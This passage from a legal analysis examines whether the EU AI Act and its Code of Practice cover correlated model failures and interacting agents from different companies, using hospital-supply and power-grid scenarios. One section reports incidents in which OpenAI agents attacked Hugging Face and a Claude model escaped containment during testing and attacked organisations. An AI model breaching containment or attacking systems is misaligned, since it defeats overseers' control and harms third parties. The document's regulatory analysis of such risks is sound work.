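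Another rule could exempt the provider of a widely used model from arranging independent external evaluations. The exemption, in Appendix 2 of the Code, covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer". A model counts if it scores no higher than a suitable older model on capability tests and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A cheap, slightly weaker model may well qualify, and it may also be the one that most hospitals buy. The provider must still check for materially different risk scenarios and other reasonable grounds for concern. Wide use in hospitals could be such a ground, but the Code doesn't mention it here.

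If a risk isn't acceptable, the provider has to reduce it before going ahead. Measure 5.1's examples of safety measures include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. In the saline case, a protocol could let the hospital's agent state how much stock the hospital has and why it wants more, so that the wholesaler's agent wouldn't mistake a flu outbreak for hoarding. A monitoring tool could alert staff when orders started to escalate.

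A provider that uses none of these techniques doesn't automatically breach the Code, because they are only examples. They also do little good if only one side adopts them. A message about a hospital's stock is useless if the wholesaler's agent can't read it or has no reason to believe it. The Code's recitals encourage providers to cooperate and share information with downstream companies, but no measure requires two competing providers to agree on a protocol.

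### What the AI Office gets to read

Before release, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.5 of the European Commission's text seems at first to be the place to report a growing dependence on one model. It requires information that helps the AI Office understand whether developing, marketing or using the model results in "material changes in the systemic risk landscape". The changes must be relevant to how providers assess and mitigate risks under the chapter.

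The measure then gives four examples:

1. scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to factors such as its size, if they suggest new ways to improve capabilities;
2. new model designs that greatly improve capabilities or save computing power;
3. information about how well safeguards work, for instance if a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to follow;
4. training techniques that make it easier to spread the work over many sites.

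All four examples concern how companies build and control models, not who depends on a model afterwards or how agents from different companies behave together. The list isn't exhaustive and the measure mentions use, so a provider that knew most of Europe's hospitals used its model would have good reason to report it. But a provider that left this out could argue that the fact is nothing like the examples.

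Other measures provide the same information less directly. The Model Report must describe how the model has been used, how the provider expects people to use it, and what the provider assumes about how others will build it into their systems. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that if another company builds an agent on the model, the agent is regulated separately from the model. The report can describe that agent only as far as the model's provider knows about it.

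### What the companies have published

Companies' public documents mostly keep to the specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It currently addresses the Code's four specified risks as its only categories. It describes a process for identifying risks that draws on outside experts, government agencies and the company's own research, but neither interaction between companies' models nor dependence in critical sectors is a category.

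OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". A faulty update that blacks out several countries overnight could meet that test, but a shared blind spot that causes deaths one at a time across hundreds of hospitals might never meet it. However, the definition also covers other foreseeable risks of severe harm.

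Parts of the framework are provisional even for the specified risks. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. If a company still lacks settled measures for risks the Code names, it is unlikely to have good ones for risks it would have to identify itself.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Its June 2026 policy proposal also has four categories of catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google has no separate compliance document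 and relies on its general safety framework. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) lists Mistral AI among the Code's 29 signatories, but Mistral doesn't seem to have published its own framework.

These categories are weak evidence of what the companies test. A study of sabotage or loss of control could involve many agents, and a company could test for collusion without giving it a category of its own. The Code also requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it lets companies remove sensitive material. The AI Office may know more because it gets the reports with almost no redactions.

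Some frameworks mention competitors for a different reason. Their "marginal-risk" clauses apply when a rival releases a potentially unsafe system and a provider considers advancing its own model in response. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The usual reasoning for these clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little to the existing danger. But for correlated failures and interaction, the presence of similar models is a reason for more caution, because a second model can remove a backup or start a feedback loop.

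### A model in 60 percent of Europe's grid operators

Suppose a frontier model runs in the control rooms of 60 percent of Europe's electricity grid operators, mostly inside software from three other firms. It diagnoses faults and recommends which lines to switch back on. Its provider has signed the Code and does only what its text literally requires.

Because critical infrastructure is among the Code's examples, the provider has to consider whether its model could contribute to blackouts. It might then argue, as the provider in the hospital case could, that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop considering that risk. The argument is doubtful, but no court has rejected it. The table shows what would follow.

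| Subject | What the provider must record | What it could leave out on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How customers use the model and how it expects them to | The share of grid operators that depend on it |
| Products built on the model | Its assumptions and, for the AI Office on request, the details it knows | Anything the three software firms haven't told it |
| The dropped risk | Its process for identifying risks and, on request, its key decisions | A separate explanation in the Model Report of why it dropped this risk |
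| Tests | Results for the risks it kept | What happens if the tool fails at every operator at once |
| Other models | Relevant information about similar models, including incidents | Which models the other 40 percent use, and whether they make the same errors |

The provider would still have to assess whether its model could help somebody attack the grid, because cyberattacks are a specified risk. In its report, it could therefore discuss attacks on power grids at length but hardly mention the grid operators among its customers.

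Growth in the model's use would give the provider a reason to reassess the risk. A material change in use is one of the Code's examples of grounds for updating the Model Report, and providers of the most capable models must update theirs at least every six months anyway, with some exceptions. If the share of operators using the model rose from 10 to 60 percent, the provider could hardly deny the change, but it could record the new customers and repeat that the risk of blackouts isn't systemic in the legal sense.

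If the provider kept the risk on its list, it would need a scenario in which many control rooms get wrong advice on the same night, a test of the model in realistic control-room software, and an estimate of the harm. It would also need criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which it could base on how many operators a single fault could affect.

Releasing updates in stages is probably the cheapest way to meet such criteria. Suppose 60 of 100 equally sized operators use the model. If every update goes to all 60 at once, a serious fault hits all 60. If each update goes to only three of them for the first week, and nine out of ten serious faults show up in that week, a fault hits 8.7 operators on average, and only one in ten reaches all 60. The provider could also keep the previous version available so that an operator could return to it within minutes.

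To stage updates this way, the provider must know which requests come from grid operators. The three software firms have that information, and the provider could require them by contract to share it. It could also ask them how long each operator can work without the model, and whether the operator's backup uses the same model. An operator may not know that its main tool and backup both depend on it.

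To find errors present in its model from the start, the provider could run its own model and the leading rival's on the same thousand past faults and count how often both get the same fault wrong. It could do this through the rival's ordinary developer interface, as Lee did with pricing. If the errors largely coincided, operators would learn that the rival's model is a poor backup and that they should train staff to diagnose faults by hand.

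The Code also allows for restricting a model's availability if its risks are unacceptable. The provider could stop selling to grid operators once it had, say, half the market. It would lose revenue, and the operators it turned away would probably buy the rival's model. The effect on the grid's safety would depend on how similar the two models' errors are and how the other operators prepare for failures. The provider can't determine either from its own records.

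## Can the AI Office examine a risk that spans several providers?

The provider in the grid example can't learn from its own records how often its model and a rival's would fail on the same night. The AI Office is better placed to find out because it can question both companies. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over models, which it uses through the AI Office.

No article of the AI Act provides for or forbids an inquiry into several providers at once. Whether the AI Office can run one depends on what each of its powers allows and how well those powers combine.

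### What each power allows

The powers over models are in Articles 89 to 93 and Article 101. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, left them unchanged but rewrote Article 75, which deals with AI systems.

| Power | Whom it addresses | What triggers it | Use on several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Providers of general-purpose models | Nothing in particular, though a downstream provider can file a complaint | Yes |
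| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The AI Office, which receives it from the scientific panel | Reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status | Possible, though the wording describes one model |
| Information request (Article 91) | A provider | The need to assess that provider's compliance, or a request from the scientific panel | Yes, through parallel requests |
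| Evaluation (Article 92) | The provider of the model | Too little information to assess compliance, or the need to investigate a systemic risk | Yes, through parallel evaluations |
| Measures up to recall (Article 93) | A provider | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Only through a separate measure for each |
| Fines (Article 101) | A provider | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to cooperate | Only through a separate decision for each |
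| Supervision of systems (Article 75) | Mainly companies that build systems on their own group's models | For a formal investigation, reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Parallel requests, but separate investigations |

Monitoring is the least constrained of these powers. The AI Office can compare every provider's Model Report and notice, for instance, that three of them mention hospitals. But monitoring alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer the Office's questions. Complaints are of limited help too, because the Lyon firm would have to name a provider and explain which rule that provider broke. If the firm noticed that two developers' models made the same mistake, it might have no breach to allege.

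A provider must answer an information request. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, a request can cover the documents a provider must keep and any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance of the provider". The power to make these requests has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. Providers based outside the EU can also receive them, because the scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

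The AI Office consults the AI Board before an evaluation. It can then demand access to a model through a developer interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 92(1)(b) allows such evaluations "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". This is the most promising power for a joint inquiry because its purpose is to understand a risk, not to check whether one company has followed the rules. But it covers only models with systemic risk, so the AI Office couldn't use it on the twenty smaller models that all miss the same heart attacks.

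The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Answers to a questionnaire aren't enough, so the AI Office would have to test the models. Article 93 requires only that restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model be necessary and appropriate, but a court would surely expect strong evidence for a recall.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it shows that this particular provider broke a rule or failed to cooperate. If two providers did everything the Act required and their agents still crashed a market, neither could be fined.

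Under the rewritten Article 75, the AI Office supervises systems from a model provider's own corporate group and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. It can also use the EU's general product rules to ask about a system's supply chain and distribution network when relevant to compliance, and the answers would be very useful for mapping dependence.

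However, the exceptions include safety components of critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and certain systems provided by banks. If the grid model's provider had built the control-room tool, a national authority would supervise the tool as a high-risk system. The legislators left national authorities to supervise AI in several of the sectors where a shared failure could do the most harm.

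### How a joint inquiry could work

The AI Office is free to use the same power on two providers in the same week and compare the results. In the grid example, it could send both providers an identical request, asking how they release updates, which of their customers sell software to grid operators and what errors customers have reported. Each would answer only for itself, and the AI Office would combine the answers.

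The AI Office could then demand access to both models to investigate a systemic risk, and test them on the same thousand past faults. Suppose each model misdiagnoses 50 of them. If the errors were independent, both models would misdiagnose about 2.5 of the same faults. If the actual number is 30, they fail together 12 times as often as expected by chance, and grid operators shouldn't rely on one as a backup for the other.

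The AI Office wouldn't have to connect the two models for this test, because it could compare a list of each model's wrong answers. Interaction is harder to test, since the models have to run together. Article 92 refers to evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", in the singular, so a provider could object that a simulated electricity market full of a rival's agents tests the market rather than its own model.

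That objection seems weak. Any test of an agent needs an environment, and the Code of Practice already tells signatories to make that environment match the model's expected use. The AI Office could plan one evaluation for each model, with the other model as part of the environment, and run both evaluations in a single simulation.

The AI Office could do some of this work without formal powers, as Lee did with pricing agents. The powers matter for getting what outsiders can't, such as customer lists, logs and model versions with the safeguards switched off. With logs from both sides of a transaction, the AI Office could also check each company's account against the other's.

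### What the scientific panel can add

Under Article 68, the scientific panel advises the AI Office and sends it alerts. The Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 allows the panel up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed the experts in June 2026.

The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Under Article 91(3), the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include issuing alerts about systemic risks and helping with evaluation methods. The request doesn't have to be part of assessing the provider's compliance, and it can go to any provider of a general-purpose model, including one whose model is below the compute threshold.

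This is probably the Act's best basis for collecting information across providers. If the panel wanted to develop a method for measuring shared errors, it could justify asking all twenty developers of the smaller models for the same test results. The Commission "may" send such requests but doesn't have to. Even if the results were alarming, the Commission couldn't evaluate the twenty models under Article 92(1)(b), because none has systemic-risk status.

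A qualified alert goes further because the Commission, after informing the AI Board, can use all its powers over models to assess the matter. The panel may issue one if it suspects that "a general-purpose AI model" poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must explain its reasons and give the provider's point of contact.

The singular wording makes it harder for the panel to raise a risk that spans several models, but probably doesn't prevent it. The panel could send an alert about each model on the same day, with the same analysis attached. A single alert would be enough for the shared grid model. For the two agents that destabilise an electricity market, the panel would have to argue that each model poses the risk because the other is present.

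The twenty smaller models are again the most difficult case. Each may contribute too little to count as a concrete risk at Union level, and Article 90 is inconsistent about whether an alert can cover them. The condition for an alert refers to any general-purpose model, while the rule on contact details refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk". The implementing regulation can't fix this, because it can set the procedure for alerts but not widen the Act.

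### Purpose and proportionality

Each information request must state its legal basis and purpose. Outside the panel's route, a request must be for assessing the compliance of the provider that receives it. The AI Office can therefore ask the Californian developer how many hospitals depend on its model if the developer has a duty to assess that dependence. It would have a weaker legal case for asking the developer for logs to assess a rival.

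The AI Office's power to ask depends on how broadly a court reads the duty to assess. If Article 55 requires a provider to assess its model in a world that contains other models, information about how those models affect its own is relevant to compliance. If the duty covers the model alone, a provider could refuse to answer, arguing that the question is unrelated to its obligations.

In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled requests for information that the Commission had sent to several cement companies, because the Commission hadn't explained clearly enough what it suspected. If the AI Office asked ten providers for "anything relevant to interaction", it would risk the same result. A request about the agents that hospitals use for ordering, limited to a few months of data, would be much easier to defend.

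Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that are strictly necessary, and requires them to delete the data when they no longer need them for the original purpose. These limits suit a single investigation better than a permanent map of which critical services use which model. The AI Office could try to justify such a map as part of continuous monitoring, but it would have to show why it needed each update.

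### Confidentiality

Article 78's confidentiality rules require the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, but they don't prevent officials who receive two companies' answers from comparing them. The rules also leave room for warnings, so the AI Office could probably tell the public that two unnamed models often make the same error, without revealing how either one works.

Problems begin when the AI Office wants to act against a provider. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, including a chance to respond before an authority orders a measure. If the evidence against one provider comes from a rival's logs, that provider will want to see them and the rival will want to keep them secret.

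For systems under Article 75, the European Parliament and Council adopted a compromise that lets the accused company see the file under negotiated terms that protect others' business secrets. The AI Office can still use what it needs to prove a breach. Competition authorities have handled similar conflicts between access and secrecy for decades, so the conflict is more likely to slow a joint inquiry than stop it.

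### Deployers and remedies

The AI Office's lack of power over deployers is more serious. Articles 88 to 94 don't let it compel the Lille hospital, the Lyon firm or a grid operator to answer questions, unless the organisation also provides a general-purpose model. Yet these organisations know what happens when the tool stops, whether a nurse checks its output and which model the backup uses. The AI Office could learn from the providers how many tools might fail together, but not how much harm that would cause.

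National authorities can obtain some of this information for high-risk systems. Since the Omnibus, they must actively cooperate with the AI Office and help it exercise its powers. This duty appears in the article on systems, so it's unclear whether the AI Office can rely on it in an inquiry into models. National authorities or the hospitals could also volunteer the information.

Remedies bind one provider at a time, which matters more for some risks than for others. A price ceiling in either of the two booksellers' programs would have ended the spiral. Similarly, the Commission could ask one electricity-trading provider to make its agents react more slowly, although that company would reasonably ask why its rival didn't have to.

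If both providers must change, the Commission can use Article 93(3), which lets it make commitments offered by a provider binding. The two providers could each commit to the same protocol for their agents. The Commission would then issue two decisions with matching terms and could fine either provider for breaking its own commitments.

This wouldn't work as well for monoculture. The useful remedy might be for half of Europe's hospitals to choose a different model or keep one in reserve, and the Commission can't order hospitals to do either under these articles. The Commission could restrict sales of the popular model, but that would punish a provider for its success and might leave hospitals with a worse tool.

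### The comparison with a sector inquiry

EU competition law explicitly gives the Commission a kind of power that the AI Act does not. Under Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can open an inquiry into a whole sector of the economy, or into one type of agreement across several sectors. It needs some sign that competition may not be working properly, such as prices that hardly move, but it doesn't have to suspect any particular company.

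In a sector inquiry, the Commission can question suppliers and their business customers, carry out inspections and fine companies for misleading answers. It can also publish a report and ask for comments. In its e-commerce inquiry from 2015 to 2017, it collected information from nearly 1,900 companies. This allowed it to find that many online retailers used software to track competitors' prices and adjust their own, which it could not have learned from any one retailer.

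Like a sector inquiry, the AI Office's evaluations under Article 92(1)(b) can start from a risk instead of a suspicion against one company. They differ in whom the AI Office can question and how it learns where to look. For example, a sector inquiry could begin with hospitals and trace the models they use, while the AI Office has to start with the models and rely on their providers to know about the hospitals.

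Article 74(11) comes closer to an equivalent power for AI systems. It lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states. Triage tools could be such a category, regardless of who made them or which models they contain. But the main requirements for those tools don't apply yet, and the power covers the systems, not the models inside them.

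The Commission could also open an ordinary sector inquiry into AI pricing agents. It wouldn't need to prove an unlawful agreement first, so it could find out how far agents keep prices high without communicating. But the information it gathers must help enforce competition law, so it couldn't open such an inquiry into missed heart attacks or faulty updates.

A sector inquiry doesn't solve the problem of remedies either, because the Commission normally has to open a case against a company to make it change its behaviour afterwards. The main advantage of the competition rules is therefore that they help the Commission find out what is happening, which is also the main difficulty with interaction and monoculture. The Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and legislators could then consider adding a power to run similar inquiries.

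### The first information requests

Before August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate access to models one company at a time. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a spokesperson promised the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, gives only the week. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

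Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. Others hadn't, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The questions covered how companies prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

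The AI Office has sent similar questions to many companies at once, so it can evidently manage parallel requests. The answers should let it compare the providers' practices, but comparing companies' safeguards falls well short of examining how their models behave together.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

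Mätzler also reports new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which might give the AI Office facts that no model provider has. The Lyon firm could use the downstream channel to report that hospitals were losing two supposedly independent tools at the same time, even if it couldn't accuse anyone of a breach.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

A more specific inquiry followed the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model had reached the internet during a test at Anthropic and attacked three organisations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient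 and sent formal requests.

The scientific panel helped write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

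Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies.

### The dispute over research and testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. In September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the Act needs an update to cover technology still in testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could nevertheless count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

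The wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. But Article 55 applies only to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market. OpenAI could argue that a model it never released has no provider in the legal sense.

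Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally. This argument would help the Commission if OpenAI's staff already used the unreleased model for everyday work, but much less if the model had run only in tests.

The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. An agent that escapes from a closed test and attacks Hugging Face doesn't fit that definition well, even though the attack happened in the real world.

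The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, although it accounted for little of the activity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls Sol OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for pre-release testing wouldn't cover its part in the attack.

The dispute matters less for agents from different companies, because they usually interact as customers' products, after both models have reached the market and the exemption no longer applies. But it could matter for the July attack, the best-documented case of interaction among large numbers of agents. If the exemption covers the attack, OpenAI could contest the AI Office's right to demand the records.

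### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit by late September. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

A small team could still run useful experiments, and the AI Office can hire outside experts. The legal work is harder to scale because each provider needs its own requests, deadlines, confidentiality arrangements and opportunity to respond. A large company can also assign more lawyers to one case than the AI Office has evaluators.

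The AI Office would also need staff to check the answers. In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, The Future Society and two other civil society organisations complained that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office would need the same ability to investigate shared dependence, because a provider may not know, or may not want to say, how many critical services use its model.

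### Has anyone asked about interaction or dependence?

No public account of the 2026 requests mentions interaction between different companies' models or the dependence of critical services on one model. These accounts give only the topics, not the full questions, so the AI Office may have asked about either.

Some of the answers could still be relevant. A full reply about the July attack would have to explain how OpenAI's agents came to work together. Replies about monitoring after release might show which sectors use a model most. But in both cases, each company reports on its own models.

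The AI Office's plans are similarly focused. At its November meeting, the scientific panel discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", risks from chemical and other weapons, and loss of control. Dependence on a shared model could fit under socio-technical risks, and tests involving agents from several companies could fit under evaluations, but the Commission's summary of the meeting mentions neither.

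In its preliminary view of agents, the European Commission also starts from the individual model, relying on each provider to consider its model's autonomy and use as an agent. The AI Office is still following developments.

The Act's advisory bodies could take up risks that span several providers. The AI Office invited panel members to propose topics for future work. A week earlier, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society among others, had discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice. If the panel chose to study shared errors or interacting agents, it could ask the Commission to send the same questions to every provider whose data the panel needed.

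## Would the rules on AI systems and incident reports catch a failure that crosses companies?

The AI Office can question several providers about one risk, but somebody has to notice it first. Two of the Act's rules on high-risk systems could help with that, because they require providers to consider how their systems interact with others. The reporting rules could also help, because they require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

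### Interaction in the rules for high-risk systems

Article 15(4) of the Act requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". Providers can meet this requirement with measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. In the case of the bad update, the Lyon firm could program its triage tool to reject a temperature of 385 degrees and alert a nurse, which would give the hospital some protection from a fault in the underlying model.

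This helps less in the saline case, because the hospital's agent was not responding to an error. Deliveries had fallen, and the agent made the shortage worse by responding as designed. Article 15(4) also mentions feedback loops, but only for systems that keep learning after release and might take in their own biased outputs. Two programs with fixed rules, like those of the booksellers, can drive each other to extremes without fitting that description.

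Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that robustness comes closer to capturing how agents fail than accuracy and consistency, the Act's other performance measures, but that making agents robust is still difficult in practice. Providers also lack an official method to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for AI systems, which covers quality management.

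Once a system is on the market, Article 72(2) requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. A firm whose agent trades with other companies' agents would struggle to argue that interaction is irrelevant. But Nugteren objects in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that each provider analyses only what its own system encounters, and that the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings.

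An analysis of only one side of the failure can still be useful. The logs of the hospital's agent would show that it ordered more each time a delivery fell short. They wouldn't show why deliveries fell short, but the pattern would be reason enough to limit repeat orders, which would break the loop.

### When several agents count as one system

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint output materially influences a high-risk decision. A firm therefore couldn't escape the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into one agent that reads applications and another that ranks them. The principle also applies to agents that interact "through linked actions" if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

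This closes a gap, because if one agent inside the recruitment tool misinterprets another's output, the fault is within one system and that system's provider is responsible for it.

Nugteren points out that it doesn't help with agents from separate companies. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in documents such as instructions and sales material. Nobody designed the hospital's and the wholesaler's agents as a pair, so no provider has specified a purpose for them together.

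The agents probably aren't high-risk individually either. The high-risk list's critical infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospital supplies. Even in the listed sectors, the draft covers only safety components, which directly protect people or property from physical harm, and excludes tools that merely make a service more efficient. The preamble to the Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, likewise excludes systems meant solely for automation or efficiency. So an agent that trades electricity would probably fall outside the category, even though electricity supply is on the list.

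The Commission can add uses to Annex III. Nugteren suggests that it consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy, depending on whether they act unprompted and how sensitive their tools are.

The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding. The consultation was due to close on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. It doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

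### Do these duties apply yet?

The Omnibus postponed Article 15 and other high-risk requirements to December 2027 or August 2028. It is less clear whether it also postponed Article 72 and Article 73, which covers incident reports. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* treats both articles as in force since 2 August 2026 for one group of regulated products.

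The wording seems to support the earlier date for Articles 72 and 73, because they are in Chapter IX and the amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. Until Article 6 applies, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor or report on.

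The timetable for guidance fits that argument. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That deadline would make little sense if providers had needed the plans a year earlier.

Providers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report incidents. For about another year, their reports may be the only ones the Act reliably produces.

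### The two reporting channels

The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for signatories' reports. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report to the national authority of the country where the incident occurred.

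The table combines the deadlines in the Code with those in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission issued the draft in September 2025 and doesn't seem to have finalised it.

| Harm | Model provider to the AI Office | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
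| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

A model provider's reporting deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved. Its first report must describe the harm, the model's involvement and the chain of events that led to the incident. Under the European Commission's text of the Code, the provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must analyze the root cause, covering the outputs that contributed to the harm and the inputs that led to them.

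For a high-risk system, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of the serious incident. An organisation using the system must also inform the provider and the authorities immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. The national authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has taken action.

### A halt in hospital deliveries

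Suppose the Lille hospital's purchasing agent comes from a software firm in Nantes and runs on the Californian developer's model. A Belgian wholesaler's agent comes from a firm in Antwerp and runs on a rival developer's model. Both models are classified as posing systemic risk, and both developers have signed the Code.

During a flu outbreak, the saline loop starts as before, with larger orders and smaller allocations. On Thursday, the wholesaler's agent, which still misclassifies the orders as hoarding, suspends deliveries to the Lille hospital and several others. A patient in Lille dies on Saturday after a delay in treatment, and on Sunday the wholesaler's staff manually restart deliveries.

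The two-day deadline wouldn't apply to deliveries that resume after three days. The draft guidance counts serious harm to basic supplies as a serious disruption, but the disruption must also be irreversible. Its examples include contaminated water, lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace.

Before the death on Saturday, the companies would have had to report only if the shortage had seriously harmed a patient. The draft counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm. The death triggers the ten-day deadline. The table shows who would have to report if the law treated both agents as high-risk and no other reporting law took precedence.

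| Who reports | To whom | By when | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian developer | AI Office | 10 days after learning of its model's involvement | The hospital's orders and the delivery notices that prompted them |
| Rival developer | AI Office | 10 days after learning of its model's involvement | The cuts and the orders that prompted them |
| Nantes firm | French authority | 10 days after learning of the death | How its agent decides when to reorder |
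| Antwerp firm | French authority, or the Belgian one if it doesn't know where the harm occurred | 10 days after learning of the death | How its agent identifies hoarding |
| Hospital | Nantes firm, then the authorities | 24 hours | The patient's death and the state of the wards |
| Wholesaler | Antwerp firm, then the authorities | 24 hours | The stock in the warehouse and the restart by hand |

The agents probably aren't high-risk, so only the first two rows are likely to apply. The AI Office might receive two accurate reports, one from the Californian developer saying that deliveries fell and the hospital's agent ordered more, and one from its rival saying that orders rose and the wholesaler's agent cut the allocation. Neither report would show that the agents were responding to each other.

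Each developer might suspect a loop. But the Californian developer can't tell whether the wholesaler cut deliveries because of the orders or because it was running out of saline. The rival developer can't tell whether the hospital needed the saline or was stockpiling it.

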